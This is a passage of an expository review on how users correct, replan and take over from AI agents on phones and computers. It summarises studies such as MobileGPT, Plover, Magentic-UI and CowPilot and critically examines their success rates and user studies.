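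All the tasks in an app share the same map, so a corrected search also helps with "Read messages from John", a task the user has never repaired. A corrected Select choice should help with fewer tasks than a corrected way of carrying out a sub-task, because it is part of one task's list. How many tasks a repair can help with also depends on the app. When MobileGPT attempted new tasks, it took 50.1% of its actions from memory in Telegram, where many tasks begin with finding a contact, but only 6.7% in Gmail, where tasks had little in common.

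Sometimes the stored properties don't identify the target, because the element has no useful label, several elements share the same label, or the app has changed. MobileGPT then prompts the language model to choose again, with an example of the correct choice from an earlier run. If the user repaired that step, the example contains the repair. In the tests with new instructions, 53 of 327 actions needed this second method, and the model got all 53 right.

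To recover a deleted email in Gmail, the agent had to open a menu called More Options. The screen had two buttons with that name, and the agent could not tell them apart, so it failed to open the right menu. After the researchers showed it which button to press, it pressed the correct one on the next run. A clearer request would not have helped, since the user's wording did not cause the failure.

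### What the success rates measure

Lee and colleagues wrote 80 tasks for eight apps, including Gmail, Telegram and Uber Eats. Each task had two instructions that differed in details such as whose tweet to reply to. The tasks took 5.3 steps on average and 13 at most.

In the first experiment, MobileGPT ran without human correction. It had up to three extra attempts to recover from an error by itself, and a run counted as a success if it reached the final screen. It completed 66 of 80 tasks (82.5%), and again completed 82.5% when it repeated the same instructions using its memory.

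In the second experiment, the agent ran the first instruction for each task. Whenever it failed to recover from an error, the researchers recorded a failure, repaired the run and let the agent finish. The corrected version went into its memory. The agent then ran the second instruction for each task and completed 79 of 80 (98.75%).

The difference between 82.5% and 98.75% therefore does not isolate the effect of repair. The first figure comes from runs without repair, the second from repeats with new details after repair, and no experiment tested new details with an unrepaired memory. Repair probably accounts for most of the gain, because repeating the tasks without it did not raise the success rate.

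Neither figure shows how well ordinary users would correct the agent, because the researchers made the repairs. They had built the agent, knew how each task should go and monitored every step, so they were unlikely to miss an error or repair the wrong stage. They did not report how long the repairs took. Ordinary users miss many errors, about half of them in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study. If users had found and repaired half of MobileGPT's 14 failures and the other half had recurred, at most 73 of the 80 repeats (91%) would have succeeded.

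Memory also saved time, with or without repairs. When tasks were repeated with new details, MobileGPT was 62.5% faster than a comparison agent that used the same prompts but had no memory, and its model costs were 68.8% lower.

Other researchers can't rerun the repair experiment with the public code as released. MobileGPT's code is on GitHub under the name mobilegptsys, but according to its instructions, the public version leaves out user repair of the memory. Anyone who wants to correct a stored task has to edit the memory files on the server by hand. The public version also now uses GPT-4o by default, so it would not exactly reproduce the original success rates.

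### Twenty-three people try the repairs

The evidence from ordinary users comes from a separate study of 23 people aged 19 to 32. In the first half-hour session, they tried three tools on a real phone: MobileGPT, Samsung's Bixby Macro (which works by demonstration), and the comparison agent without memory. They asked for hotels in Las Vegas, then hotels in New York, then restaurants in Las Vegas. After each task, they rated the tools from 1 to 7.

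| Task | Bixby Macro | Agent without memory | MobileGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Same task, new details | 3.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Similar task | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

On the new task, the difference between the two agents could be due to chance, but MobileGPT did clearly better once it could reuse what it had learned. Participants disliked recording a new macro for every small change, and found the agent without memory convenient but too slow. These ratings show that people value reuse, but participants were not yet repairing anything.

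In the second session, participants tried repairing MobileGPT's errors. After a short tutorial, they asked it to change a contact's phone number, not knowing that the researchers had planted an error at each of the three stages. They rated the repair process 64.6 on the System Usability Scale (standard deviation 16.9), slightly below the usual average of 68. With 23 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57 to 72, so the process may be about as usable as an average product. The task was also unusually hard, since few runs would need all three repairs.

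Participants rated the need for repair at 4.7 out of 5 and its effectiveness at 4.8. They evidently wanted the feature even though they found it only moderately easy to use. Lee and colleagues did not report how many participants completed each repair, how long it took or how often participants tried the wrong repair. The tutorial had also prepared participants to look for mistakes, which people at home may not do.

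The researchers then asked participants how accurate an agent would have to be. Without repair, they wanted it to succeed 96% of the time on average, which means one failure in 25 runs. With repair, they would accept 84%, or about one failure in six. Participants gave these figures after a single session, and nobody observed whether they would keep using an agent that failed that often. MobileGPT's own success rate on new tasks was slightly below 84%.

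The study also didn't compare its repair design with another. Participants might have done as well or better with a single text box to describe what went wrong, or a button for finishing the task by hand. The ratings therefore support offering some form of repair, but they can't show that people benefit from a separate repair method for each stage.

### Other ways to learn from users

*Prompt2Task* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives users more ways to correct a phone agent. The agent collects information about the task, including online tutorials, then writes a list of instructions and turns these into actions. Users can correct its decisions by chatting, choosing from options, editing the text or demonstrating. A separate part of the agent uses GPT-4 to judge how reliable each proposed action is and asks for help only when it seems necessary. The agent stores the corrections in a knowledge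 base for later tasks.

In a test with 2,500 written requests for 100 tasks, Prompt2Task succeeded 95.24% of the time, compared with 22.28% for a baseline. It needed an average of 0.69 user interventions per new task, so the 95.24% reflects the work of the agent and a user together. Correction alone can't account for this success rate, because the agent also had tutorials and checked its own decisions. Still, the result suggests that an agent can succeed often without asking for help at every step.

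Researchers have also measured how much a demonstration helps an agent when no user is correcting it. In *LearnAct*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected human demonstrations of phone tasks in advance. Their system extracts knowledge from these recordings and, for each new request, gives the agent the knowledge from the relevant ones.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 19.3% to 51.7% accuracy on recorded tasks when given one demonstration of a similar task in the same app. In live tests on 101 AndroidWorld tasks, the small model UI-TARS-7B-SFT improved from 18.1% to 32.8%. Both models were weak by current standards, and agents that already complete nearly all of AndroidWorld have much less to gain. Demonstrations should still help with apps and personal routines that are new to a model. In the transport app Citymapper, accuracy rose from 14.1% to 69.4%. But these demonstrations were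 carefully prepared recordings of successful runs, while a user's correction is shorter, covers only part of a task and may contain a mistake.

*ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) studied what users do with a demonstration after giving it. ALLOY works in a desktop web browser. It watches the user perform a task and draws the inferred sub-tasks as connected boxes, each with its own instructions. Users can rewrite a box's instructions, record it again or change how the boxes connect. To reuse the result, they describe what is different, such as another phone model, and ALLOY replaces the old details.

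Twelve people aged 20 to 24 each completed three tasks, one with ALLOY, one by building the boxes by hand and one with written instructions alone. They judged for themselves whether the result was satisfactory. These are the numbers satisfied at the first attempt:

| Task | ALLOY | Built by hand | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting about a trip on social media | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
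| Planning a weekend trip | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Collecting news about US visa rules | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All tasks | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The researchers concluded that demonstration was more helpful for complex tasks. Participants' ratings were consistent with this. On the two harder tasks, they rated their experience at 6.1 out of 7 with ALLOY and 4.0 with written instructions. In the table, however, ALLOY had an advantage over written instructions only on the easiest task. Neither pattern is reliable, because each group had only four people. When reusing their ALLOY task, all 12 participants adapted it to a new variant within two attempts.

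Participants corrected ALLOY before running the task, by changing how the sub-tasks fitted together, and after a bad result, by rewriting the instructions for the sub-task that had caused it. One participant rewrote instructions after seeing incorrect departure information in the result. Few people checked what ALLOY was learning during the demonstration, and only two of the 12 noticed that the boxes were changing as they worked. On a phone, where the demonstration fills the whole screen, it would make even more sense to wait until afterwards to show users what the agent has learned.

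### When a saved repair pays

Saving a repair costs time now and may save time later. Let R be the extra time it takes to save the repair, beyond what the user would spend rescuing the current run anyway. Let n be the number of future runs that use the repaired step, p₀ the probability that such a run fails without the repair, p₁ the probability that it fails with it, and C the time lost in each failure. Without the repair, the user can expect to lose n × p₀ × C. With it, the expected loss is R + n × p₁ × C. The repair pays if the second amount is smaller, which means

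n × (p₀ − p₁) × C > R

The times in this table are invented, because Lee and colleagues did not publish theirs. Each repair takes two extra minutes.

| Error | Failure rate before and after repair | Time lost per failure | Future runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent nearly always picks the wrong one of two identical buttons | 90%, 10% | 3 min | 1 |
| The agent occasionally misses a button | 20%, 10% | 3 min | 7 |
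| The agent occasionally messages the wrong person | 20%, 10% | 30 min | 1 |

An error that happens on every run is worth repairing even if the user expects to repeat the task only once, but an occasional slip is worth repairing only if the task is frequent or the consequences are serious. A repair also helps with other tasks that share the sub-task, so a user who corrects how the agent searches for contacts in Telegram may recover the time spent on the correction within a day.

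After one failure, the user can't be sure which kind of error it was. Suppose one in ten of a user's tasks fails 90% of the time and the others fail 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a single failure means a 67% chance that the task is one of those that usually fail, and a second failure in a row raises this to 97%. If a repair takes a while, it can therefore make sense to wait for a second failure, provided that failure has minor consequences.

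Teaching a whole task takes longer than repairing part of one. In SUGILITE's lab studies, teaching took three to six times as long as doing the task by hand. If the automated task then runs without attention, the user recovers the time after roughly three to six uses. Li, Mitchell and Myers conclude that teaching is worthwhile for many repetitive tasks. But they had not yet studied SUGILITE in daily life, where users might overestimate how often they will repeat a task.

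### Repairs that go stale or generalize wrongly

The calculation above holds only if a repair keeps working, but an app update can move, rename or remove the button the user demonstrated. SUGILITE can handle small changes because it identifies a button by its label, its place in a list or its position beside another element, but a larger redesign can still break its scripts. MobileGPT can fall back on the language model, but the example it then gives the model comes from the old version of the app. The 53 successes with this method came from new instructions, and Lee and colleagues did not report a test across app updates.

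Suppose that before each run there is a probability q that the app has changed and broken the repair. The expected number of runs in which the repair still works is then

(1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)ⁿ

This sum stays below (1 − q) / q however large n becomes. With q = 0.1, we can expect a repair to work in fewer than nine runs in total, so the occasional slip in the table would need 13 future runs instead of seven to justify a repair. With q = 0.2, the limit is four, and repairing the slip would never be justified. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that a broken repair does no harm, when an agent that follows an outdated example may do worse than one with no memory.

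A repair can also generalize wrongly from the start. If the system keeps "Bob" as a fixed name, the repair helps only with messages to Bob. Replacing the name with a parameter can make the repair too broad. For example, if the user has two contacts called Bob and corrects the agent by tapping the second one, the resulting rule fits both. MobileGPT would have to rely on the model to infer from the earlier example what distinguished the right Bob, which might be a surname, a photo or just his position in the list. SUGILITE's method of asking for the reason would help here, but the user would have to answer another question.

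Because tasks share sub-tasks, a bad correction carries over to other tasks just as a good one does. A user who teaches the agent the wrong search button in one task may later see failures in several others, with nothing on the screen linking them to the original correction. Users therefore need a way to look up, change and delete what the agent has learned. They can do this through ALLOY's boxes or, if they are able to edit them, MobileGPT's memory files.

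Lee and colleagues suggest that users could also share their app memories, so that not everyone has to teach the same task. In the payback formula, n would then include other people's runs, so even a slow repair of a rare error could be worthwhile. But one person's mistake could mislead many others, and a saved repair might contain private information. Li, Mitchell and Myers note that people hesitate to share automation scripts because of this privacy risk.

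## Changing the rest of the plan during a run

A saved repair helps in later runs, but a user in the middle of a run usually just wants that run to succeed. Suppose the request is "Find out when my train leaves on Saturday and send Bob the time." The agent looks up the train, then opens the group "Bob's birthday" by mistake. The obvious correction is to type a new instruction, such as "No, the other Bob".

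A fresh prompt is often a poor repair. It gives the agent a new aim without specifying which finished work to keep, so the agent may plan the whole task again and look up the train a second time. If it has already sent a message, it may send another. The prompt can also leave the target unclear, since "the other Bob" could be any of several people in the list. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe both problems in desktop agents in *PLOVER*. Their system avoids them by changing only the unfinished part of the plan, though they accept that a new prompt may be good enough for short, routine or low-risk tasks.

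### Pointing at the right app or screen

Sovite, the phone system that shows its reading of a command on a screenshot, was an earlier answer to the unclear target. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Repairs of Conversational Breakdowns in Task-Oriented Dialogs*, presented it in 2020, when phone assistants still matched each command to a task they already knew. The correction depends on what Sovite misunderstood:

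- **Wrong app.** "Find a place for tonight" brings up a restaurant-booking app, but the user wants a hotel. The user names Booking.com instead. If Sovite hasn't learned to use that app, it compares the app's store description with the tasks it knows, and may offer to book a room through the Hilton app.
- **Right app, wrong task.** Expedia sells flights as well as hotel rooms. The user opens the flight page and taps a floating button, and Sovite looks for the known task that best matches the text on that page.
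- **Wrong value.** The user drags the highlight from "Espresso" to "Iced Espresso", or extends the selected text from "The Lego" to "The Lego Movie".

If no known task fits, the user can demonstrate a new one, starting from the screen they have just pointed out.

Ten people tried Sovite in seven scenarios, six of which contained a misunderstanding. They noticed 57 of the 60 errors and fixed all 57, and none of them changed the scenario that Sovite had understood correctly. They caught a far larger share of errors than people did in the Microsoft research on web agents, but their job was easier because the evidence fitted on one or two screenshots and the researchers had told them to check every response. Two of them still missed that the start and destination of an Uber ride were reversed. One explained that the request had seemed clear, so he had mainly checked that Sovite had opened the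 right screen.

The study took place over video calls, with an experimenter operating the phone on participants' instructions, so Li and colleagues did not measure time. They estimate that ordering a coffee by hand takes up to 14 taps on eight screens, while a Sovite user reads one screenshot and corrects it if necessary.

Sovite helps only before the agent acts. It can't repair a run that goes wrong halfway or handle a request that involves several apps, and it doesn't keep corrections after the conversation ends.

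### How Plover keeps the finished steps

Plover works on desktop computers and uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that newer ones have since overtaken. A planner writes a list of steps, and a separate executor carries them out with the mouse and keyboard. The user can edit the plan before approving it. Once the run has started, the plan at time t has two parts, the completed steps C and the pending steps U:

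Pₜ = (Cₜ, Uₜ)

When the user sends a correction X, the planner writes a new version under one condition:

Pₜ₊₁ = Update(Pₜ, Xₜ), where Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ

A correction can therefore rewrite U but must leave C exactly as it was. For the message to Bob, a repair might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Completed (C) | Look up Saturday's train; open the chat with Bob | Unchanged |
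| Pending (U) | Type the departure time; tap Send | Return to the chat list; open the chat with Bob Lee; type the departure time; tap Send |

The agent keeps the train time and doesn't search for it again. But the rule preserves only the record of the run, which can be wrong. C still lists "open the chat with Bob" as completed, although the agent opened the group chat instead. If the agent had already typed the message there, the new U would also need a step to delete it.

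The planner can change one step (a local edit), a short sequence of steps (a regional patch) or all the remaining steps (a full replan). The planner favours the smallest change that fits the correction. The repair in the table is a regional patch. If the user decided to email Bob instead, the planner would probably need a full replan, but it would still keep the train time.

Before applying the change, Plover shows the old and new plans side by side, with a summary of the differences and a list of what it has inferred about the user's wishes. The agent follows the new plan only after the user approves it. A branching history keeps each version and the reason for the change.

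Reviewing a proposal also takes effort. One of the six people who tried an early prototype mistook the proposed plan for additions to the current one. Another wanted to change a single step without accepting a whole new plan, and two found it tiring to go through the steps one by one. Venkatesan and colleagues redesigned the interface in response, but did not test the new version with users.

### Text, marks and direct edits

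Plover's users can correct a run in three ways. One is text guidance, an ordinary instruction such as "skip this step and go to export". This is quick to give but can be ambiguous when several items on the screen look alike.

In such cases, the user can draw on a screenshot and add a short label. Plover calculates the smallest rectangle containing all the marks and sends it to the planner with the screenshot. If the words and the marks seem to disagree, the planner prioritizes the marks. A circle around the right row in the chat list would show which Bob the user means.

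All six people who tried the prototype found marks more precise than words alone for showing a location. But one expected to use text most of the time, another pointed out that users can't mark something outside the screenshot, and a third still needed words to explain what the agent should do at the marked location. Marks may be harder to use on a phone. Sovite showed its screenshots at about half size, which made them harder to read and small highlights hard to tap.

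The third option is to edit the plan directly by rewriting, adding, deleting or reordering pending steps. This suits runs where the agent interprets the screen correctly but follows the wrong plan.

### Detecting a stuck run

Plover can also propose a repair without waiting for the user to notice a problem. It reduces recent actions to general types, such as click, scroll and wait, and then looks for repeated sequences. It also checks whether the screen has stayed the same, because repetition alone doesn't prove that the agent is stuck. A second try may work, just as an unchanged screen may mean that the app is still loading.

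To compare screens, Plover turns each of the last three screenshots into a perceptual hash, a short string of bits that is similar for similar pictures. It counts the bits that differ between the hashes of consecutive screenshots, and treats the run as stuck if both counts are 40 or lower. It then stops the current step, marks it as failed and proposes a new one with a brief reason.

The threshold of 40 looks too high. The researchers' other measurements use 64-bit hashes, and two unrelated hashes of that length would differ in about 32 bits. If the detector uses the same length, even a completely new screen would usually count as unchanged. Plover might then interrupt an agent that was making progress on repetitive work, such as ticking a long list of boxes.

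Like MobileGPT's automatic checks, the detector can't catch an isolated wrong action, such as opening "Bob's birthday", so the user still has to notice it.

### How many runs Plover could rescue

Venkatesan and colleagues chose 38 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had previously failed in OSWorld-Verified, a test of agents on desktop computers. They ran all 38 again in Plover without help. This time the agent completed 12, partly completed 10 and failed 16. The paper's first author then repeated the 26 unsuccessful tasks, stepping in when needed:

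| Result without help | Tasks | Full success with help | Partial success with help | Failure with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | 16 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 17 | 6 | 3 |

Tasks needed an average of 2.04 interventions each. A text instruction took less than 15 seconds, a plan edit less than 20 and a marked screenshot less than 30. These times exclude watching the run, noticing the error and deciding how to fix it, which may take much longer.

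The researchers intended the test to show the upper limit of what such repairs can achieve. The first author knew the system and had already seen the tasks go wrong, advantages an ordinary user would not have.

Some of the gain may also come from trying again. The agent had failed all 38 tasks before, yet it completed 12 of them (32%) on the unaided run in Plover. At that rate, it would have completed about eight of the remaining 26 on a second unaided run. The true number would probably be lower, because tasks that fail twice tend to be harder. Help therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement, but measuring how much would require a second unaided run.

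The test shows that an expert can rescue many failed runs by changing the rest of the plan. But it also had no group that used fresh prompts, so it doesn't show whether changing the plan works better than explaining the task again.

### Matching the repair to the failure

The researchers listed the causes of each failure and the repairs used. Fourteen of the 26 tasks had two causes, so some tasks appear twice in this table:

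| What went wrong | Tasks | Full success, partial success, failure | Most common repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent kept acting without making progress | 12 | 7, 2, 3 | Plover's own proposal (12 tasks) |
| The plan had a wrong or misplaced step | 9 | 5, 2, 2 | Plan edit (6) |
| The agent missed or misread something on the screen | 7 | 6, 1, 0 | Text guidance (4) |
| The agent chose the right action but performed it wrongly, for example by clicking in the wrong place | 5 | 3, 1, 1 | Marked screenshot (4) |
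| The agent misjudged the state of the app, for example by assuming that an action had worked | 5 | 3, 2, 0 | Text guidance (4) |
| The agent lacked necessary knowledge, such as a spreadsheet formula | 2 | 0, 2, 0 | Text guidance (2) |

The pairings make sense, since a mark shows where to click and a user can explain in a sentence that a document hasn't been saved. But the table lists only one expert's choices, and nobody tried different repairs on the same failure.

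Combined errors were harder to repair. With help, the agent fully completed 10 of the 12 tasks that had a single cause of failure, but only 7 of the 14 that had two. The three tasks that still failed all had two causes. This is a reason to correct an error before the agent builds on it.

In two of the three, the agent started with a wrong plan and then stopped making progress. The repairs were marks on screenshots and Plover's own proposals, and neither plan was edited. Venkatesan and colleagues conclude that some tasks need correction during planning, because too much has already gone wrong by the middle of the run.

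### Agreeing on a plan first

Magentic-UI, the web agent from the Microsoft studies, lets the user correct the plan before the first action. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues call this co-planning (*Magentic-UI*, 2025). If a request is unclear, the agent asks a question. Otherwise it shows a plan in plain language, which the user can edit directly, change by sending a message, or regenerate. The run starts when the user accepts the plan. If the agent later decides it needs a new plan, it returns to planning and asks for approval again.

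A small correction early is meant to save the user more effort later. For example, a user who asks for a Surface laptop charger may see that the agent plans to search Amazon, and can send it to Microsoft's own shop instead. Plans were short enough to check quickly, with a median of two steps in three of the four benchmarks tested.

To measure the value of human input, Mozannar and colleagues used a language model to simulate the user. They tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and sometimes writing code. Magentic-UI, running on GPT-4o, answered 30.3% correctly on its own. It answered 51.9% correctly with a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan for each question, and 42.6% with one that had no such plan but ran on a stronger model.

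These gains don't come from co-planning alone. The simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck, and supplied an answer whenever the agent gave none. The better-informed simulated user supplied answers in 18% of tasks, or about 29 questions, while the total gain was about 35 questions. The researchers did not report how many of the supplied answers were correct, so better plans may explain most of the improvement or very little.

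Twelve people also tried Magentic-UI on the pizza, tuna and aquarium tasks. They rated it 74.6 on the System Usability Scale, somewhat above average. They often edited plans before a run, mostly to add their own preferences, and several found this easy.

Changing the plan during a run worked less well. Ten of the 12 tried it, with mixed results, and three were disappointed that the agent did not take up their changes. One said, "it seemed like it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Three also found it excessive to have to approve a revised plan after requesting the change themselves. Plover's approval step could irritate users in the same way, at least for small edits whose effect is obvious.

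Four participants wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there. Plover's rule forbids this because C can't change.

### Running a step again

*Cocoa* does let users change the rest of the plan during a run. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built it into a document editor for scientists, again using GPT-4o. A researcher highlights a question, such as how agents can ask people for feedback, and chooses one of several proposed plans. Each step is assigned to either the agent or the researcher, and the researcher can reassign it. For example, the agent might search for papers while the researcher decides how they are connected.

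The researcher can run the whole plan at once or pause after each step. They can also remove irrelevant papers from a step's result, rewrite the step and run it again. If the later steps no longer make sense after a change, Cocoa replaces them.

Sixteen researchers compared Cocoa with a chat window that used the same agent, working on questions from their own projects. They completed 86 steps in Cocoa, edited 28 of them (33%) and reassigned 15 (17%). These are the median ratings out of 5:

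| Rating | Chat | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer | 3 | 4 |
| Easy to use | 4.5 | 4 |
| Generally useful | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Only the difference in steering was statistically significant, and no participant rated Cocoa lower than the chat for steering. Participants also spent less of the session just reading output with Cocoa (34%) than with the chat (54%). So they felt more in control and were more active, but did not find the results more useful. Feng and colleagues did not measure whether the results were more accurate.

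In the lab, most participants left nearly all the steps to the agent. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week, they kept more steps for themselves, especially those that called for judgement. Some participants also regretted that replanning replaced old steps whose results they might still need.

Cocoa can offer this freedom because searching for papers twice does no harm. On a phone, running "send the message" again sends a second message. Plover's stricter rule is safer for such actions, but Cocoa's works well for steps that only gather information, such as looking up a train. A phone agent could combine the two by letting users repeat only the steps that changed nothing.

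### When editing makes a good plan worse

All these designs assume that people improve the plans they edit. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people recruited online. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The researchers rated the initial plans from 1 to 5 and measured how often each task ended correctly:

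| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Plan editing only | Checking actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | 5 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
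| Average | 3.8 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Plan editing had a statistically significant effect on success in two tasks. It helped with the currency exchange, where the original plan put two transactions into one step although the software could carry out only one action per step. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but few did. In the alarm task, the original plan was already perfect, and editing made it worse. All three plans that started out perfect were worse on average after editing.

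Part of this damage comes from the test's strict format. An edit could make sense to a person but break the rule of one action per step. A current agent would probably handle such an edit without trouble. Participants also used the delete button 394 times and the add button only 183 times, and deleting a step removed all its details.

The trust results depend less on the old model. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct result. Those who could not edit the plans trusted the three flawed ones as often as the three perfect ones, 87% of the time, so their trust did not indicate a plan's quality. Letting people edit did not make their trust more accurate, and made it less accurate in the alarm task. It also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

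Flawed plans may be convincing because each step looks reasonable by itself. When Venkatesan and colleagues had Plover repeat 25 recorded sequences of actions without help, the agent could carry out 97% of the steps in its plans, but the plans covered only 62% of the phases in the recordings. Some of the missing phases may have been unnecessary, since the recordings came from semi-random exploration. Still, a user who checks only whether each step makes sense won't notice a missing step.

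Even with a perfect plan, the agent in the trip task usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6% to 23% when participants checked the agent's actions, so most of them still missed the error or failed to fix it.

Whether it pays to edit every plan depends on how many are flawed. Let b be the share of flawed plans, f the rise in the success rate when people edit a flawed plan, and s the fall when they edit a good one. Editing every plan raises the overall success rate only if

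b × f > (1 − b) × s

In the currency task, f was about 0.115 across both ways of carrying out the plan. In the alarm task, s was about 0.135. With these values, editing helps only if more than 54% of plans are flawed. Results from two tasks and an old model aren't enough to set a reliable threshold, but the formula shows why routine editing becomes harder to justify as agents get better at planning.

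The calculation applies to people who are only checking the agent's work. The study by He and colleagues took its tasks from an existing dataset and compared each result with a fixed correct answer, so participants could correct a plan but had no reason to add their own preferences. Magentic-UI's users edited plans mainly to add such preferences. A user has to tell the agent which shop they trust or which of two Bobs they mean, so even a well-written plan may need an edit.

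## Taking control, handing it back and undoing mistakes

Some steps are easier to do than to explain. A user who sees the agent open "Bob's birthday" instead of the chat with Bob Lee can take over, open the right chat and let the agent write the message. Users should do other steps themselves, such as entering a password. In both cases, the agent can continue properly only if it knows what the user changed. Taking over doesn't undo the agent's earlier actions, so the user may also need a way to reverse them.

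### A takeover from pause to handback

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension in which a person and a web agent share a task. Before each action, the agent highlights its target and gives a reason. If the user doesn't object within five seconds, the agent goes ahead. A takeover then works like this:

1. The user pauses the run or rejects the proposed action.
2. The user clicks, types and scrolls on the page as usual, while the extension records these events.
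3. The extension turns the record into something the agent can use. The raw events include stray clicks and mouse movements, so GPT-4o removes these and rewrites the rest in the same form as the agent's own actions.
4. The user presses Resume. The agent chooses its next action from the current page and the history of the run, which now includes what the user did.

MobileGPT's note to the model after a repair serves the same purpose as the third step. The record should leave out secrets. After a login, the agent needs to know that the user has signed in, but not the password.

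A user may pause the agent while the model is still choosing an action. If the software carried out that action a moment later, the user and the agent would be operating the same app at once. TaskVM, a prototype described in *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by numbering the versions of a task. The number goes up when the user changes something during a pause, and the software discards any action the model chose under an old number. It can't cancel an action that the app has already received.

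### When the agent misses what the user did

Suppose the user opens the chat with Bob, sends the message and hands control back. An agent that doesn't register these actions still has "open the chat with Bob" as its next step. It may go back to the group chat, or open Bob's chat and send the message again.

Reading the screen again prevents some of these errors, but an agent may act on its memory instead of what the screen shows. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a desktop computer. An agent had to change a document's font, but an attempt to return to an earlier point in the run had left a terminal window covering the font menu. The agent scrolled down to look for Times New Roman as if the menu were still open.

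The screen may also look the same after something has changed. When a user adds a song to a playlist, the app may show a brief confirmation and then the same screen as before. *UIAnchor* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why its phone agent intercepts such messages inside Android. An agent without this ability could easily add a song again after the user had already added it during a takeover. UIAnchor's method requires a modification to Android that ordinary phones don't have.

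Neither example involved a takeover by a user, so they show how a handback could fail but not how often it does.

### What CowPilot's test measured

Huq and colleagues tried CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark for web agents. Three of the paper's authors acted as the users. They worked with GPT-4o and with Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model:

| Who did the tasks | Success rate | Agent's actions per task | Person's actions per task |
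|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama and a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| A person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, the person took only 15.2% of the actions, and success was almost twice as high as when the agent worked alone. It is less clear that the person and agent together did better than a person alone. If all three authors did every task, the success rates of 95% together and 89% alone correspond to about 77 and 72 successes in 81 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. With Llama, people took about four actions per task and still succeeded slightly less often than without an agent.

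The share of actions also understates the user's effort, because the user has to check every action the agent proposes. At up to five seconds each, checking six actions can take about half a minute. The authors knew their system well, so they might have caught errors that other people would have missed.

Handbacks were also less common than one might expect from the low share of human actions. The agent completed 52% of the tasks itself, and the person took the last step in the other successful ones.

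### Why people step in

The best evidence on ordinary takeovers comes from CowCorpus, a collection of 400 runs by 20 people using CowPilot with GPT-4o. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recruited participants aged 20 to 30, nearly all daily AI users. Each participant did ten set tasks, such as finding a return flight within a budget, and ten of their own choice. They could try a task up to three times and chose which run to submit, so the collection may contain fewer bad runs than everyday use would produce.

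Participants stepped in for three main reasons:

- The agent had made an error or got stuck. For example, it chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product.
- The agent was not doing what the user wanted. Sometimes it ignored a stated condition, such as shoes under $100. In other cases the user had left something out and realized this only on seeing the agent's choice, for example when it picked a brand of toothpaste.
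- The website was too difficult for the agent, or the user didn't want to risk a mistake. Drop-down menus and CAPTCHAs often caused trouble, and some users took over before an action they could not reverse.

The researchers also measured when each person stepped in and what happened next. Two of their measures are:

intervention frequency = number of interventions / total number of actions by the agent and the user

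handback rate = interventions after which the agent acts again / all interventions

Suppose a user's runs contain 50 actions in total. If the user steps in five times and the agent carries on after four of those interventions, the intervention frequency is 10% and the handback rate is 80%. An intervention counts once, however many actions the user takes before handing control back.

Using these measures, along with the timing of interventions and the ratio of user actions to agent actions, the researchers sorted the participants into four styles:

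| Style | How often users step in | When | What they do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | No clear pattern | Leave the agent to finish |
| Collaborative | When it seems necessary | Earlier in the run | Consistently hand control back |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many actions | Fairly late | Hand control back some of the time |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Usually finish the task themselves |

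These styles are useful descriptions, but they may not be fixed types of user. The researchers set the number of groups at four, which leaves an average of five people in each. The handback rate also counts a user who only taps the final "Confirm" button as not handing control back, even though the agent has nothing left to do. Some people in the Takeover group may therefore be checking the last step rather than rejecting the agent's help.

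The paper gives two figures for how many actions participants took themselves, one about three times the other. CowCorpus is therefore more reliable evidence of why people stepped in than of how much work they had to do.

### Predicting when a user will step in

An agent that could predict interventions could pause at those moments and otherwise let the user do something else. Guo and colleagues trained models to do this, using runs from the three groups that intervened. The models saw the history of the run, the current page and the agent's next action, and then predicted whether the user would step in. The test covered 251 steps, and users had intervened at 37 of them. The reported scores imply these counts:

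| Method | Steps predicted correctly | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict no intervention | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 12 | 55 |
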